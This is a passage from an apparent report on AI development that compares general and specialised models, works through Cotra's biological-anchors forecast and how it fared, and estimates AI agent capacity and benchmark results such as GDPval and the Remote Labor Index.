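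Specialized systems became competitive again in 2026. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes a system that scored 535 out of 600 on that year's IOI problems under the contestants' time limits. The best human scored 498. But the system started as Nemotron-3-Ultra, a general model with 550 billion weights, and its extra training data were worked solutions by another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

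On the previous year's problems, the extra training raised Nemotron's average in a single attempt from 45.5% to 50.7% of the points. Two general models scored higher, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaging 55.3% and GLM 5.2 averaging 66%. The specialised model did much better when it could submit ten solutions at a time and use the scores to improve the next ten. Its total rose from 344 points after the first round to 502 after the fifth. GLM 5.2 might well do better still with the same procedure, so the result is stronger evidence for specialised ways of using a model than for specialised weights.

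In mathematics the move towards general models was clearer. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some problems. They scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score. A year later, general models from Google and OpenAI read the problems in English, kept to the contestants' time limit and scored 35, a gold-medal score. Google had given its model some extra training on proofs, so it was still somewhat specialised. By 2026 Claude Opus 5, a general model, had scored a perfect 42, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026).

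The widest comparison covers vision. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested GPT-6 Astra and five other general systems on 34 visual abilities. The table shows a selection of the results, and higher scores are better.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in photographs | 89.1 | 78.4 |
| Outlining objects in photographs | 81.3 | 77.0 |
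| Locating organs in 3D scans | 73.9 | 59.4 |
| Following outlines through a video | 84.5 | 91.0 |
| Estimating body poses | 75.2 | 83.6 |
| Locating findings in chest X-rays | 61.5 | 81.8 |
| Locating things in satellite images | 26.4 | 75.5 |
| Identifying structures in tissue samples | 23.8 | 57.1 |

Some of Astra's rivals in the study were older general models. On the 17 abilities where the rival was clearly built for the task, Astra won nine and lost eight. In two of the wins, generating and editing pictures, Astra wrote instructions for a separate image model, which drew the pictures. The rivals also differ in quality. The specialist that Astra beat on 3D scans dates from 2024, and a newer one might have won.

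Astra did best when the task was mainly to understand a scene, and worst when the output had to be exact or the subject was rare. When it brightened a dark photograph of a bowling lane, it added a fifth pin to the four that were there. The same kind of error could be serious in a medical scan, though it may not matter in a holiday photo.

### Where specialised systems keep an advantage

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, fits this pattern. It learned from more than 100,000 structures that biologists had measured over decades, and it outputs the position of each atom. Reading papers about proteins is a poor substitute for that training. Chess engines have a different advantage, since they can practise against themselves without limit and check millions of positions a second. They also run on a phone, so there would be little reason to pay for a language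 model to play chess, even if it could learn to play as well.

Small specialised models can also match large general ones in some fields of science. In *FrontierMat*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 330 multiple-choice problems about recent results in materials research. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%. A small open model that uses 3 billion weights at a time scored 36.7% before extra training on materials science and 55.4% after it, which is statistically level with Astra. Its average on general tests didn't fall. The researchers used their own benchmark to guide the training, which may have inflated the score, but the small model also improved on other materials tests.

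*Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) reports that a neuroscience model with 14 billion weights beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by an average of 4.8 points on questions that link several facts. It adds that the same training would probably improve a leading model further. Many other small specialist models have likewise beaten a general model without that extra training. The general model's developer could often regain the lead by training it on the same material, but whether they would depends on how much the task is worth.

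In business, the case for specialising is usually about price. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) reports an experiment on banking tasks in which the instructions were adapted to each model's typical failures. One setup also sent hard cases to a larger model. The 7% excludes the developers' time. If the leading model costs $1 a case and the adaptation costs $20,000, the saving of 93 cents a case covers the adaptation after about 21,500 cases. A large bank might handle that many in a day, but a small firm might never reach that number.

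A more expensive model isn't always better. The World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026) describes tests of a system for handling suppliers' invoices in which the most capable and expensive setup performed worst.

### What decides between them

To see how the main costs interact, suppose there are 1,000 tasks, ranked by value. Over a few years, each is worth $1 billion divided by its rank, so the first is worth $1 billion, the second $500 million, the third about $333 million, and the last $1 million. Together they are worth about $7.5 billion.

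The figures in this example are invented. A narrow system costs $20 million to build and 5% of its task's value to run. A broad program costs $2 billion to train, $0.5 million to adapt to each task, and 15% of the task's value to run. For another $6 million, the developer can cut the program down to a small version for one task, which costs only 5% of the task's value to run.

| Approach | Tasks covered | Value of work | Running cost | Building cost | Left over |
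|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems wherever they pay | 47 | $4.4bn | $0.2bn | $0.9bn | $3.3bn |
| One broad program | 1,000 | $7.5bn | $1.1bn | $2.5bn | $3.9bn |
| Broad program plus small versions for 16 tasks | 1,000 | $7.5bn | $0.8bn | $2.6bn | $4.1bn |

A narrow system for the 48th task would cost more than it earned, so nobody would build one. The broad program makes the 953 tasks from the 48th onward worth automating. The most profitable approach still uses small, specialised versions of the broad program for the top 16 tasks, which account for 45% of the value. These systems all come from the broad program, but someone who saw them doing nearly half the work might conclude that the program hardly mattered.

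The result depends heavily on how much each narrow system costs to build. If each cost $10 million instead of $20 million, narrow systems would leave as much profit as the broad program alone. At $2 million each, they would cover 474 tasks and leave $5.5 billion in profit, more than any option in the table. Drexler's proposal in effect relies on automated development to bring the cost down this far. It could, but so far the cheapest way to build most specialised language systems is to start from a foundation model.

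The narrow systems can match the broad program's profit while covering less of the work. At $10 million each, they cover about 95 of the 1,000 tasks and 69% of the value. Suppose the 1,000 tasks make up all intellectual work that can pass through a computer, or 46% of American wages. In the task model with workers alone, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and nobody changing tasks, output could then rise to at most about 1.5 times its starting level with the narrow systems and 1.9 times with the broad program. Because the profits are equal, firms would have no reason to consider that difference when choosing between them.

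The example leaves out errors that occur when work passes from one system to another. Suppose a job has five steps, and a different narrow system does each step correctly 98% of the time. If each of the four handovers succeeds 97% of the time, the job succeeds 80% of the time. A broad program that does each step correctly only 96% of the time, but needs no handovers, would succeed 82% of the time. Narrow systems therefore do best on tasks that stand alone, such as reading a scan, and worse on jobs where each step depends on the details of the last.

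Scarce data can favour a broad program or a narrow system, depending on where the data are scarce. A laboratory with only 50 labelled slides can't train a good system from scratch, but a broad program may be able to learn from those 50 because of its earlier training. When data are plentiful inside one profession but rare on the web, a specialist system trained on them can perform far better than a broad program, as the satellite and tissue results suggest. The broad program's developer can buy the same data, though for a small field it may not be worth the effort.

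Broad programs have the clearest advantage on tasks that nobody has planned for. When a government announces a new tariff, an importer can give the text to a broad program the same morning. A narrow system for the task would not exist until somebody noticed the demand, gathered examples and built it. Such tasks may each be small, but a growing economy keeps producing them, and many will disappear before a narrow system could recover its cost.

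### General ability from a network

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general by itself. The paper calls this patchwork AGI. In its example, one agent takes on a financial report. It gets a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then writes the summary.

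Tomašev and colleagues argue mainly from cost. A leading model is too expensive for most tasks, so firms buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and a large market in specialised agents develops to serve them. How capable this network of agents becomes depends on how easily they can find and hire one another. Shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol for connecting models to tools, make this easier. The network could improve gradually, or a better way of assigning tasks could make it much more capable at once. The researchers warn that people might not notice, because there would be no single system to test. They suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member can solve alone.

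There is little evidence yet that combining different leading models adds much breadth. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* compares them on 14 benchmarks. The best single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 97.6% of the top score on each, so a router that picked the best model for each benchmark would gain only 2.4 points. Choosing a model for each question might gain more. In Chen and colleagues' materials test, 61% of the problems were solved by at least one general model, while the best single model scored 53.7% even with credit for partial answers. But some of the extra solutions were probably lucky guesses, and a real router would sometimes pick a model that got the answer wrong.

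These figures may not be a fair test of the patchwork idea, which depends more on agents with different tools and data than on several similar chatbots. Astra's trouble with satellite images is a better example, because a specialised model can supply what Astra lacks. Still, AI agents have so far coordinated badly, and a larger network has more handovers that can go wrong.

*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) makes the stronger claim that training alone won't remove some of the weaknesses of single models. On one test, leading models scored at least 96% on questions about what had been observed, but only 20–75% on questions about what would have happened in other circumstances. The paper predicts that better training alone won't bring the second score within 10 points of the first, and that adding software to check and store the model's work will close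 most of the gap. The prediction is useful because it could easily turn out to be wrong. Even if it's right, the software could be built around a single set of weights, so the prediction doesn't favour a network of different models.

One broad program could also exist alongside many narrow systems. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes up the patchwork hypothesis in a proposal for governing economies of AI agents. It points out that a single general system would still have to deal with less capable agents and with people.

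### What counts as one program

A program is one set of trained weights plus the software around them, so most borderline cases are easy to classify. The classification matters to the economy only in some cases.

A router that sends each request to one of several models gives customers access to several programs through one interface. Customers may not notice, and the economic effect depends on what the models can do together. But the difference between one program and several matters for a forecast based on training costs, because each model needs its own training run. The forecast has to include the cost of every model if each covers a different part of the economy, whereas any one of them might have been enough if they are all broad.

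A model with expert sub-networks is still one program. It contains many "experts" but uses only a few of them for each token, which makes it cheaper to run. Ficek and colleagues' larger model, for example, has 550 billion weights but uses 55 billion at a time. Developers normally train the experts together, and an expert can't do a job on its own. An expert doesn't necessarily correspond to a subject such as law, and *DBES* (2026) proposes ways to measure how specialised the experts are.

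A team of copies is also one program, even if one copy plans, another writes and a third checks. Different instructions and notes can give the copies different roles, but they share weights, so they tend to have the same blind spots. A team gets more work done than a single copy and may catch more careless errors, but it isn't much broader.

A broad program that calls narrow tools still counts as one program, just as an accountant who uses a spreadsheet is one worker. Rasheed and colleagues found that tools could improve some of Astra's results for only 4–20% more than the original cost, while more reasoning could cost up to 13 times as much, sometimes for little gain. A gap in the program's own abilities therefore matters less if a good tool exists, though the program still has to use the tool at the right times and detect wrong results. If people have to build a new tool for every task,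 the broad program saves them less work than it seems to.

Adapted versions are the hardest case because each has its own weights and is, strictly speaking, a separate program. But the 16 small versions in the example cost $96 million together, compared with $2 billion for the training they share, so for forecasting it makes sense to treat the family as one program. This no longer makes sense if every job needs its own expensive version, which could happen if notes turn out to be a poor substitute for learning on the job. At $6.5 million per version, only 146 of the 1,000 tasks would be worth covering, and the broad program would lose most of its advantage in breadth.

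## Computing power to train it and run enough copies

Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative program. She measured it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as an addition or a multiplication) rather than dollars, because the price of an operation keeps falling. Running the program also takes computing power, which limits how many copies can work at once. A program that could do any office job would hardly change the economy if the world's chips could run only a thousand copies of it.

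### From the brain to a training run

Cotra began with estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain, which ran from about 10^13 to 10^16 FLOP a second, and took 10^15 as the middle. She then guessed that a program built with 2020 methods would need about ten times as much, or 10^16. The evidence for this step was thin. Machines tend to use a hundred to a thousand times as much energy as their natural counterparts. But GPT-3 used only somewhat more computing power than a bee's brain and seemed more sophisticated than a bee. A program doing an office worker's job could also do without many of the skills people evolved for survival.

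She assumed that such a program would respond between 0.1 and 10 times a second, and that each weight would take part in 1 to 100 operations each time. This gave a median of 3×10^14 weights, about 300 times as many as the trillion in Kimi K2.6, a leading open model of 2026. More weights need more training data. From earlier experiments, Cotra estimated that the data would grow with the number of weights to the power 0.8, so that ten times as many weights need about six times as much data. For 3×10^14 weights, that came to about 10^13 data points. The total is then:

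training FLOP = 10^16 per second × 10^13 data points × H seconds per data point = 10^29 × H

H, the effective horizon, is the amount of experience, in seconds at a human pace, that the program needs before it's possible to measure whether a change to its weights helped. For predicting the next word, H is about a second. If a program managed research projects and could be judged only by the final result, H could be months or years. Cotra considered values from one second to a billion seconds, or 32 years, so H alone could raise the total a billionfold. Her totals are about ten times higher than the formula gives, probably because she combined whole ranges of estimates instead of their middle values.

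### The six anchors

Cotra got three possible answers from the three ranges for H, and she added three more that used biology differently. She called all six "biological anchors". Each weight in the table is her probability that the anchor describes the way to train a transformative program with the least computing power.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
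| Lifetime | Training takes as much computing as a brain does by age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | H is between 1 second and 17 minutes | 10^31 to 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | The program has as many weights as the human genome has bytes, with a long horizon | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | H is between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | H is between 12 days and 32 years | 10^37 to 10^38 | 15% |
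| Evolution | Training repeats all the computing done by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes more than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

Where the table has a range, Cotra's report and Epoch AI's summary differ by about a factor of ten. The summary also swaps the report's weights for the short and long horizons, giving 15% to the short and 20% to the long.

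The lifetime anchor needed the largest correction. Without it, a transformative program would have been easily affordable in 2020, because a brain performs only about 10^24 operations in 32 years. At the high end of the range, Cotra estimated the computation done by evolution by assuming that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each with the brainpower of a nematode worm.

### From computing power to a date

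To turn these totals into dates, Cotra projected the price of computing, the most that anyone would spend on one training run, and how much better algorithms would reduce the computing needed. A rough version of the calculation uses the medium horizon, which falls in the middle of her weights.

She expected the most expensive run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, which would buy 4×10^26 FLOP at 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar. For this anchor, she expected better algorithms to halve the requirement every two years, from 3×10^34 FLOP to about 5×10^33 by 2025. That is still 13 million times the amount that run would use. After 2025, spending would double every two years and the price of computing would halve every two and a half. Together with better algorithms, these trends would narrow the gap 2.6-fold a year and close it in about 17 years, in 2042.

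But Cotra expected all three trends to level off. Spending on a single run would rise to at most 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and algorithms could improve only about a thousandfold for this anchor. Her median for all the anchors together was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The model gave an 8% chance by 2030 and 78% by 2100. She thought a reasonable person could put the median as early as 2040 or as late as 2080.

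### How the forecast fared

Cotra's projection of computing power was very good. Her figures for 2025 give 4×10^26 FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Developers don't publish the size of most runs, so there may well have been larger ones since.

The forecast underestimated progress in algorithms. A review by the blogger Scott Alexander, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), relies on John Crox's comparison of Epoch AI's data with a later version of the model. The comparison uses effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra's model and the later version predicted that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Computing power alone grew 3.6-fold, as much as the models had predicted for computing power and algorithms combined.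 Algorithms became three times as efficient each year, instead of the predicted 1.3 times or so.

Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative program, because researchers can't work directly on reducing the computing needed to train something that nobody has built. Later research found that the measured rate of progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and is slowest on easy tasks like the one in that study. Even without her adjustment, halving every 16 months is an improvement of only 1.7 times a year.

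By a rough calculation, the medium-horizon requirement had fallen to about 1.2×10^32 FLOP by 2025 if algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020. That is 250,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the gap would close in a little over five years, around 2030. The later version, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, originally gave 2043, but Crox also got 2030 when he put Epoch AI's numbers into it.

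However, a date of 2030 requires algorithms to improve far beyond Cotra's ceiling of a thousandfold improvement. If they improved threefold each year, they would have reached that ceiling during 2026. If progress stopped there and only computing power kept growing, by a factor of 3.6 a year, the medium-horizon date would be about 2034. That is still much earlier than 2050, but it would require training runs 60,000 times the size of Grok 4's.

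### Two early objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, rejected the whole method. He didn't think engineers' computing needs could be estimated from the brain's computing power, and he expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that the date should be earlier than 2050, because if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

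Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right about the shorter timeline but that the new approach hasn't appeared, because progress has come mostly from larger training runs and steadily better algorithms. The best candidate for a new approach is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Alexander regards reasoning models as a change in the trend that is too small to explain the error in the forecast. But they moved a good deal of the computing from training to answering, a shift Cotra's model doesn't track.

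The anchors remain untested, since nobody has trained a program that everyone agrees is transformative. According to Alexander, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized program with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. That isn't evidence that the middle anchor is right.

Alexander also rules out the shortest horizons, because programs can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a finished program can do, while Cotra's is the delay before training gets useful feedback. Programs get feedback on every token in pretraining, and the best of them can now do some tasks that take a person a week. Reinforcement learning on longer tasks contributed to that, but the result still suggests that short-horizon training contributes a lot to the ability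 to do long tasks, which supports the anchors that require less computing power.

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If computing gets cheap enough, even repeating evolution eventually becomes affordable. Alexander finds this unfair, since a forecast based on a continuing trend can still be useful for calculating where the trend leads. Nostalgebraist's more important criticism turned out to be one made almost in passing, that the result also depended on a weakly supported guess about algorithms.

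Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, came closest to identifying both problems in advance, though he had two more years of data. He expected algorithms to improve faster than the model assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident, because it used single values for the rates at which computing got cheaper and algorithms improved. Using a range for the rate of algorithmic improvement would have given early dates more probability.

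### How many workers the copies amount to

Training the program takes so much more computing power than running one copy that anyone able to train it could also run a huge number of copies. Suppose training takes 100 days and 3×10^31 FLOP, which is Cotra's medium-horizon estimate after a thousandfold improvement in algorithms. The computers must then perform about 3.5×10^24 FLOP a second. If each copy needs 10^16 FLOP a second, the same computers could run about 350 million copies.

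A copy can also work through nights and weekends. Counting full-time workers by the hours they put in:

full-time workers = (available capacity ÷ capacity per copy) × (168 ÷ 40) × speed

The second factor is 4.2, the number of hours in a week divided by the number a person works. Speed is how much work a copy does in an hour compared with a person. The formula assumes the work is good enough to use.

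The computing capacity each copy needs depends heavily on how much text it has to keep in its context. To produce a token, the chips must read the program's weights from memory, about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6. The chips can read the weights once for many copies, but they have to read each copy's context separately. A copy working through a large codebase therefore needs far more capacity than one answering a short question.

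Nvidia's newest chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that if they all ran Kimi K2.6, they could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000 tokens of context. Users expect at least 35 tokens a second from each copy, so the chips could run roughly 570 million copies on short requests or 14 million on the long ones.

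In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) consider all the AI chips that manufacturers could produce from 2025 to 2027, given the expected supply of memory. They count a continuously running session of a coding agent as one copy. They estimate only hours, so the table sets speed to 1 throughout.

| Chips and program | Copies at once | Full-time workers | Compared with 100 million US knowledge workers |
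|---|---|---|---|
| Newest Nvidia chips, end of 2025, Kimi K2.6, long requests | 14 million | 60 million | 0.6 times |
| The same, short requests | 570 million | 2.4 billion | 24 times |
| Chips produced 2025–27, most capable models | 33–167 million | 140–700 million | 1.4–7 times |
| The same, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model | 1.9 billion | 8 billion | 80 times |

If about a fifth of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers do mainly intellectual work, there are about 700 million such workers. At the highest estimate, copies of the most capable models would just match these workers' total hours. Copies of the cheaper model would provide about eleven times as many hours.

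Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the chips' capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity grew more because Li's index also counts memory and the connections between chips, which newer designs have greatly improved. If the number of workers in the table's first row also grew 4.6-fold, it would rise from 60 million to about 280 million in a year.

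A benchmark from Artificial Analysis replays real coding sessions to measure how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip for Nvidia's GB300, compared with 1.4 for the older H200. A jump this large probably won't happen with every new chip.

All these counts use existing programs, and a transformative one might need much more computing power to run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100s at the start of 2026. Each H100 can perform about 2×10^15 simple operations a second. If each copy needed Cotra's 10^16 operations a second, all those chips together could run about 3 million copies at full speed, equal to 13 million full-time workers. The computing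 power each copy needs is therefore a bigger source of uncertainty than the number of chips.

More hours also don't guarantee better work. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would be dramatically more capable than a few. This may not matter much for ordinary office work such as preparing tax returns, where each return is a separate job. It matters more for a hard research problem that nobody can divide.

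### When hard tasks need more computing

A reasoning model can improve its answer to a hard question by working on it longer. When it does, the number of copies running at once stays about the same, but each finishes fewer tasks, so each copy's speed in the formula falls.

Suppose the chips could do the work of 400 million people on ordinary tasks, but one task in ten needs 100 times as much computing as the rest. The average task then needs 10.9 times as much computing as an ordinary one, so the same chips do the work of only 37 million people. That tenth of tasks uses more than 90% of the capacity. If copies were five times as fast as people on ordinary tasks, the total would rise to about 180 million. A company could also keep people on the tasks that need the most computing if people were cheaper.

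In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) analysed about 21,000 posted prices and found that the price of a token from a model of given quality roughly halved each year. But the cost of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens per task.

Once programs can do a task, the cost of using them for it can fall much faster than Zhu's average. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. A transformative program too expensive to run widely at first might become affordable within a year or two, though the newest and hardest work would stay expensive for longer.

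### Chips, power and money

Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025, rather than logic chips. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

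The largest training runs have been growing faster than that, by about five times a year since 2020. This can't continue for long, because the largest run's share of new capacity roughly doubles each year. A developer that started with 2% would need 64% after five years. Epoch AI concludes that training could keep growing at this pace only if the whole industry built faster, which would take dramatic economic changes. Investment is already close to $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of American GDP. Cotra's ceiling for a single training run was 1% of GDP, but the $1 trillion also covers running the programs and everything else AI companies do.

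The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. One of the largest, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, uses 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. Running at a third of its peak speed for 100 days, it could perform about 4×10^27 FLOP, eight times as many as Grok 4's training took. With six years of threefold annual improvements in algorithms, that is equivalent to about 3×10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is far more than Cotra's lifetime anchor but 3 to 30 times less than her short-horizon one.

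Electricity is a problem mainly because the industry needs so much of it at once. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's total use at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's. Running 1.9 billion copies of a cheap model would take about 31 gigawatts at the GB300's measured rate of 61,400 agents per megawatt. On H200s, at 2,600 agents per megawatt, it would take about 730 gigawatts, more than the United States uses on average. Li and Bye warn that delays in building data centres could keep some of the chips in their estimate from coming online on time.

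No single program would have all this capacity. According to Epoch AI, most AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading models, and several companies share the part that does. If one program had a fifth of the chips in Li and Bye's estimate, its copies would work as many hours as 28–140 million full-time workers. The size of the American knowledge workforce falls within that range, but even the top of the range is no more than a fifth of the world's intellectual workers.

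Someone also has to pay for the copies. Five large cloud companies were together on course to invest more than their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth would increasingly depend on borrowing or new investors. Li and Bye calculate that if customers paid current prices for only 20% of the planned computing power, AI companies would earn $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

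Li and Bye therefore see a risk of far more agents than customers want. Epoch AI's compute crunch article predicts a shortage instead, because token use has been growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold. Employees at Meta still averaged only around a million output tokens a day, about a third of what one copy produces running nonstop at 35 tokens a second. Both forecasts could be right at different times, with a shortage while people find more uses for agents and a glut if the planned chips arrive first.

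## What current programs can do across occupations

Having enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of a program would matter little if the program could do only a few jobs. Researchers test how many jobs a program can do by giving it assignments from many occupations and comparing its work with a professional's. The results depend heavily on which assignments they choose and what they count as success.

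### GDPval

*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, introduces an OpenAI test of the same name that covers ordinary office work. The team started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, then took the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay from each. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year and include lawyers, accountants, film editors, pharmacists and estate agents.

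Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task takes an expert about seven hours on average. In one, the program has to write a quote for a customer of a medical equipment maker, using a price list and international standards that it must look up.

To grade a result, another expert in the same occupation reads the request, compares two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a person and one by the program, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Each comparison takes more than an hour, so OpenAI graded only 220 of the tasks this way. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. In an update of *GDPval* presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, the top figure was roughly 74%.

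GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons with experts, tied 14% and lost 26%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. Its score of 74% counts both wins and ties. A program exactly as good as the experts would win as often as it lost, so with the same share of ties it would score 57%, not 100%. GPT-5.2 Pro was therefore somewhat better than the experts on these tasks.

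But the score measures which result a grader preferred, not how many results an employer could have used. A usable report can lose because it looks clumsy, and a poor one can win because the expert's report was also poor. The graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

Some early failures came from carelessness rather than a lack of knowledge. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to look at its pages before submitting them, the squares disappeared and its results against the experts improved by five percentage points. Across all models, the most common reason for losing was not fully following the instructions.

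GDPval's main limitation is that each request contains all the relevant background and the program answers once, without being asked for changes. Patwardhan and colleagues found that results got worse when they gave the program less context. GDPval also leaves out tasks that need a lot of unwritten knowledge, a company's own software, or communication with other people.

The occupational labels can therefore mislead. One concierge task is to write a procedure for booking guest houses at a golf club, which is a small part of the job. Similarly, a program that does well on the nursing tasks is good at nurses' paperwork. Registered nurses are on the list because GPT-4o classified at least 60% of their work as digital, although Dingel and Neiman found that few healthcare practitioners could work from home.

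### Why GDPval-AA can't compare programs with people

Many of the newer scores that carry GDPval's name come from a different test. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses OpenAI's tasks but compares models only with one another. It turns the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. On the usual scale, if one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is:

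1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Artificial Analysis sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600 and rates other models relative to it. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866. This 266-point gap means it should win about 82% of its comparisons with the DeepSeek model. Because the ratings compare models only with each other, they don't measure whether either model is as good as an accountant or another human expert.

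Brand and Burnham tried to connect the two scales in February. Claude Opus 4.6 was well ahead of GPT-5.2 on GDPval-AA, so they thought it might score above 74% in a comparison with experts. Their guess is reasonable, but another model, Gemini 3 Pro, graded GDPval-AA at the time, and its grades may differ from an expert's.

Ratings also depend on how long a program keeps working. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the previous version of the test. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol. Astra is stronger by most other measures, so it may have scored lower because it stopped too soon.

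### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that freelancers had already completed, most of them for paying clients. Mazeika and colleagues bought past work from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 projects. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost $633, while the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

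The work includes product animations, floor plans, musical arrangements, data analysis and games. The program gets the client's brief and files. Trained evaluators then compare its result with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

| Date | Program | Projects completed to standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
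| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. By these scores, the best program went from 6 projects to 99 in about a year. Some of the early progress came from better working conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first programs had one hour per project and little useful software. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the programs in the mid-2026 tests had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second copy that criticised the work until it approved it. But new working conditions probably don't explain why Fable 5.2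 scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1, which came out two months earlier.

Other freelancers wouldn't average 100% on this test either, because some would do worse work than the original freelancer. The gap between 41.3% and a competent human's score is therefore smaller than it appears, but measuring it would require giving the same projects to more people.

A success rate of 41% is also worth less than a 41% saving, because the client doesn't know in advance which projects will succeed. Suppose the client lets the program try first and hires a freelancer if the result isn't good enough. Suppose an attempt costs $150, the most that the Center for AI Safety allowed for Fable 5, and checking the result costs $50. The average project then costs:

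$200 + 0.587 × $633 = $572

That saves only about 10%. A project at the median price of $200 would cost $317 this way, so it would be cheaper for the client to go straight to the freelancer. If the attempt and the check together cost $40, the median project would cost $157, so it would be worth letting the program try first. For small jobs, reducing the cost of an attempt could matter as much as improving its quality.

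### Agents' Last Exam

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both miss large parts of the economy. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts the occupations whose work is mainly digital into 55 fields and finds that GDPval covers 16 of them and the Remote Labor Index 14. Sixteen earlier tests combined miss 13 of the fields. The new exam has tasks in all 55, from brain imaging and circuit-board layout to legal fees. More than 250 experts contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks.

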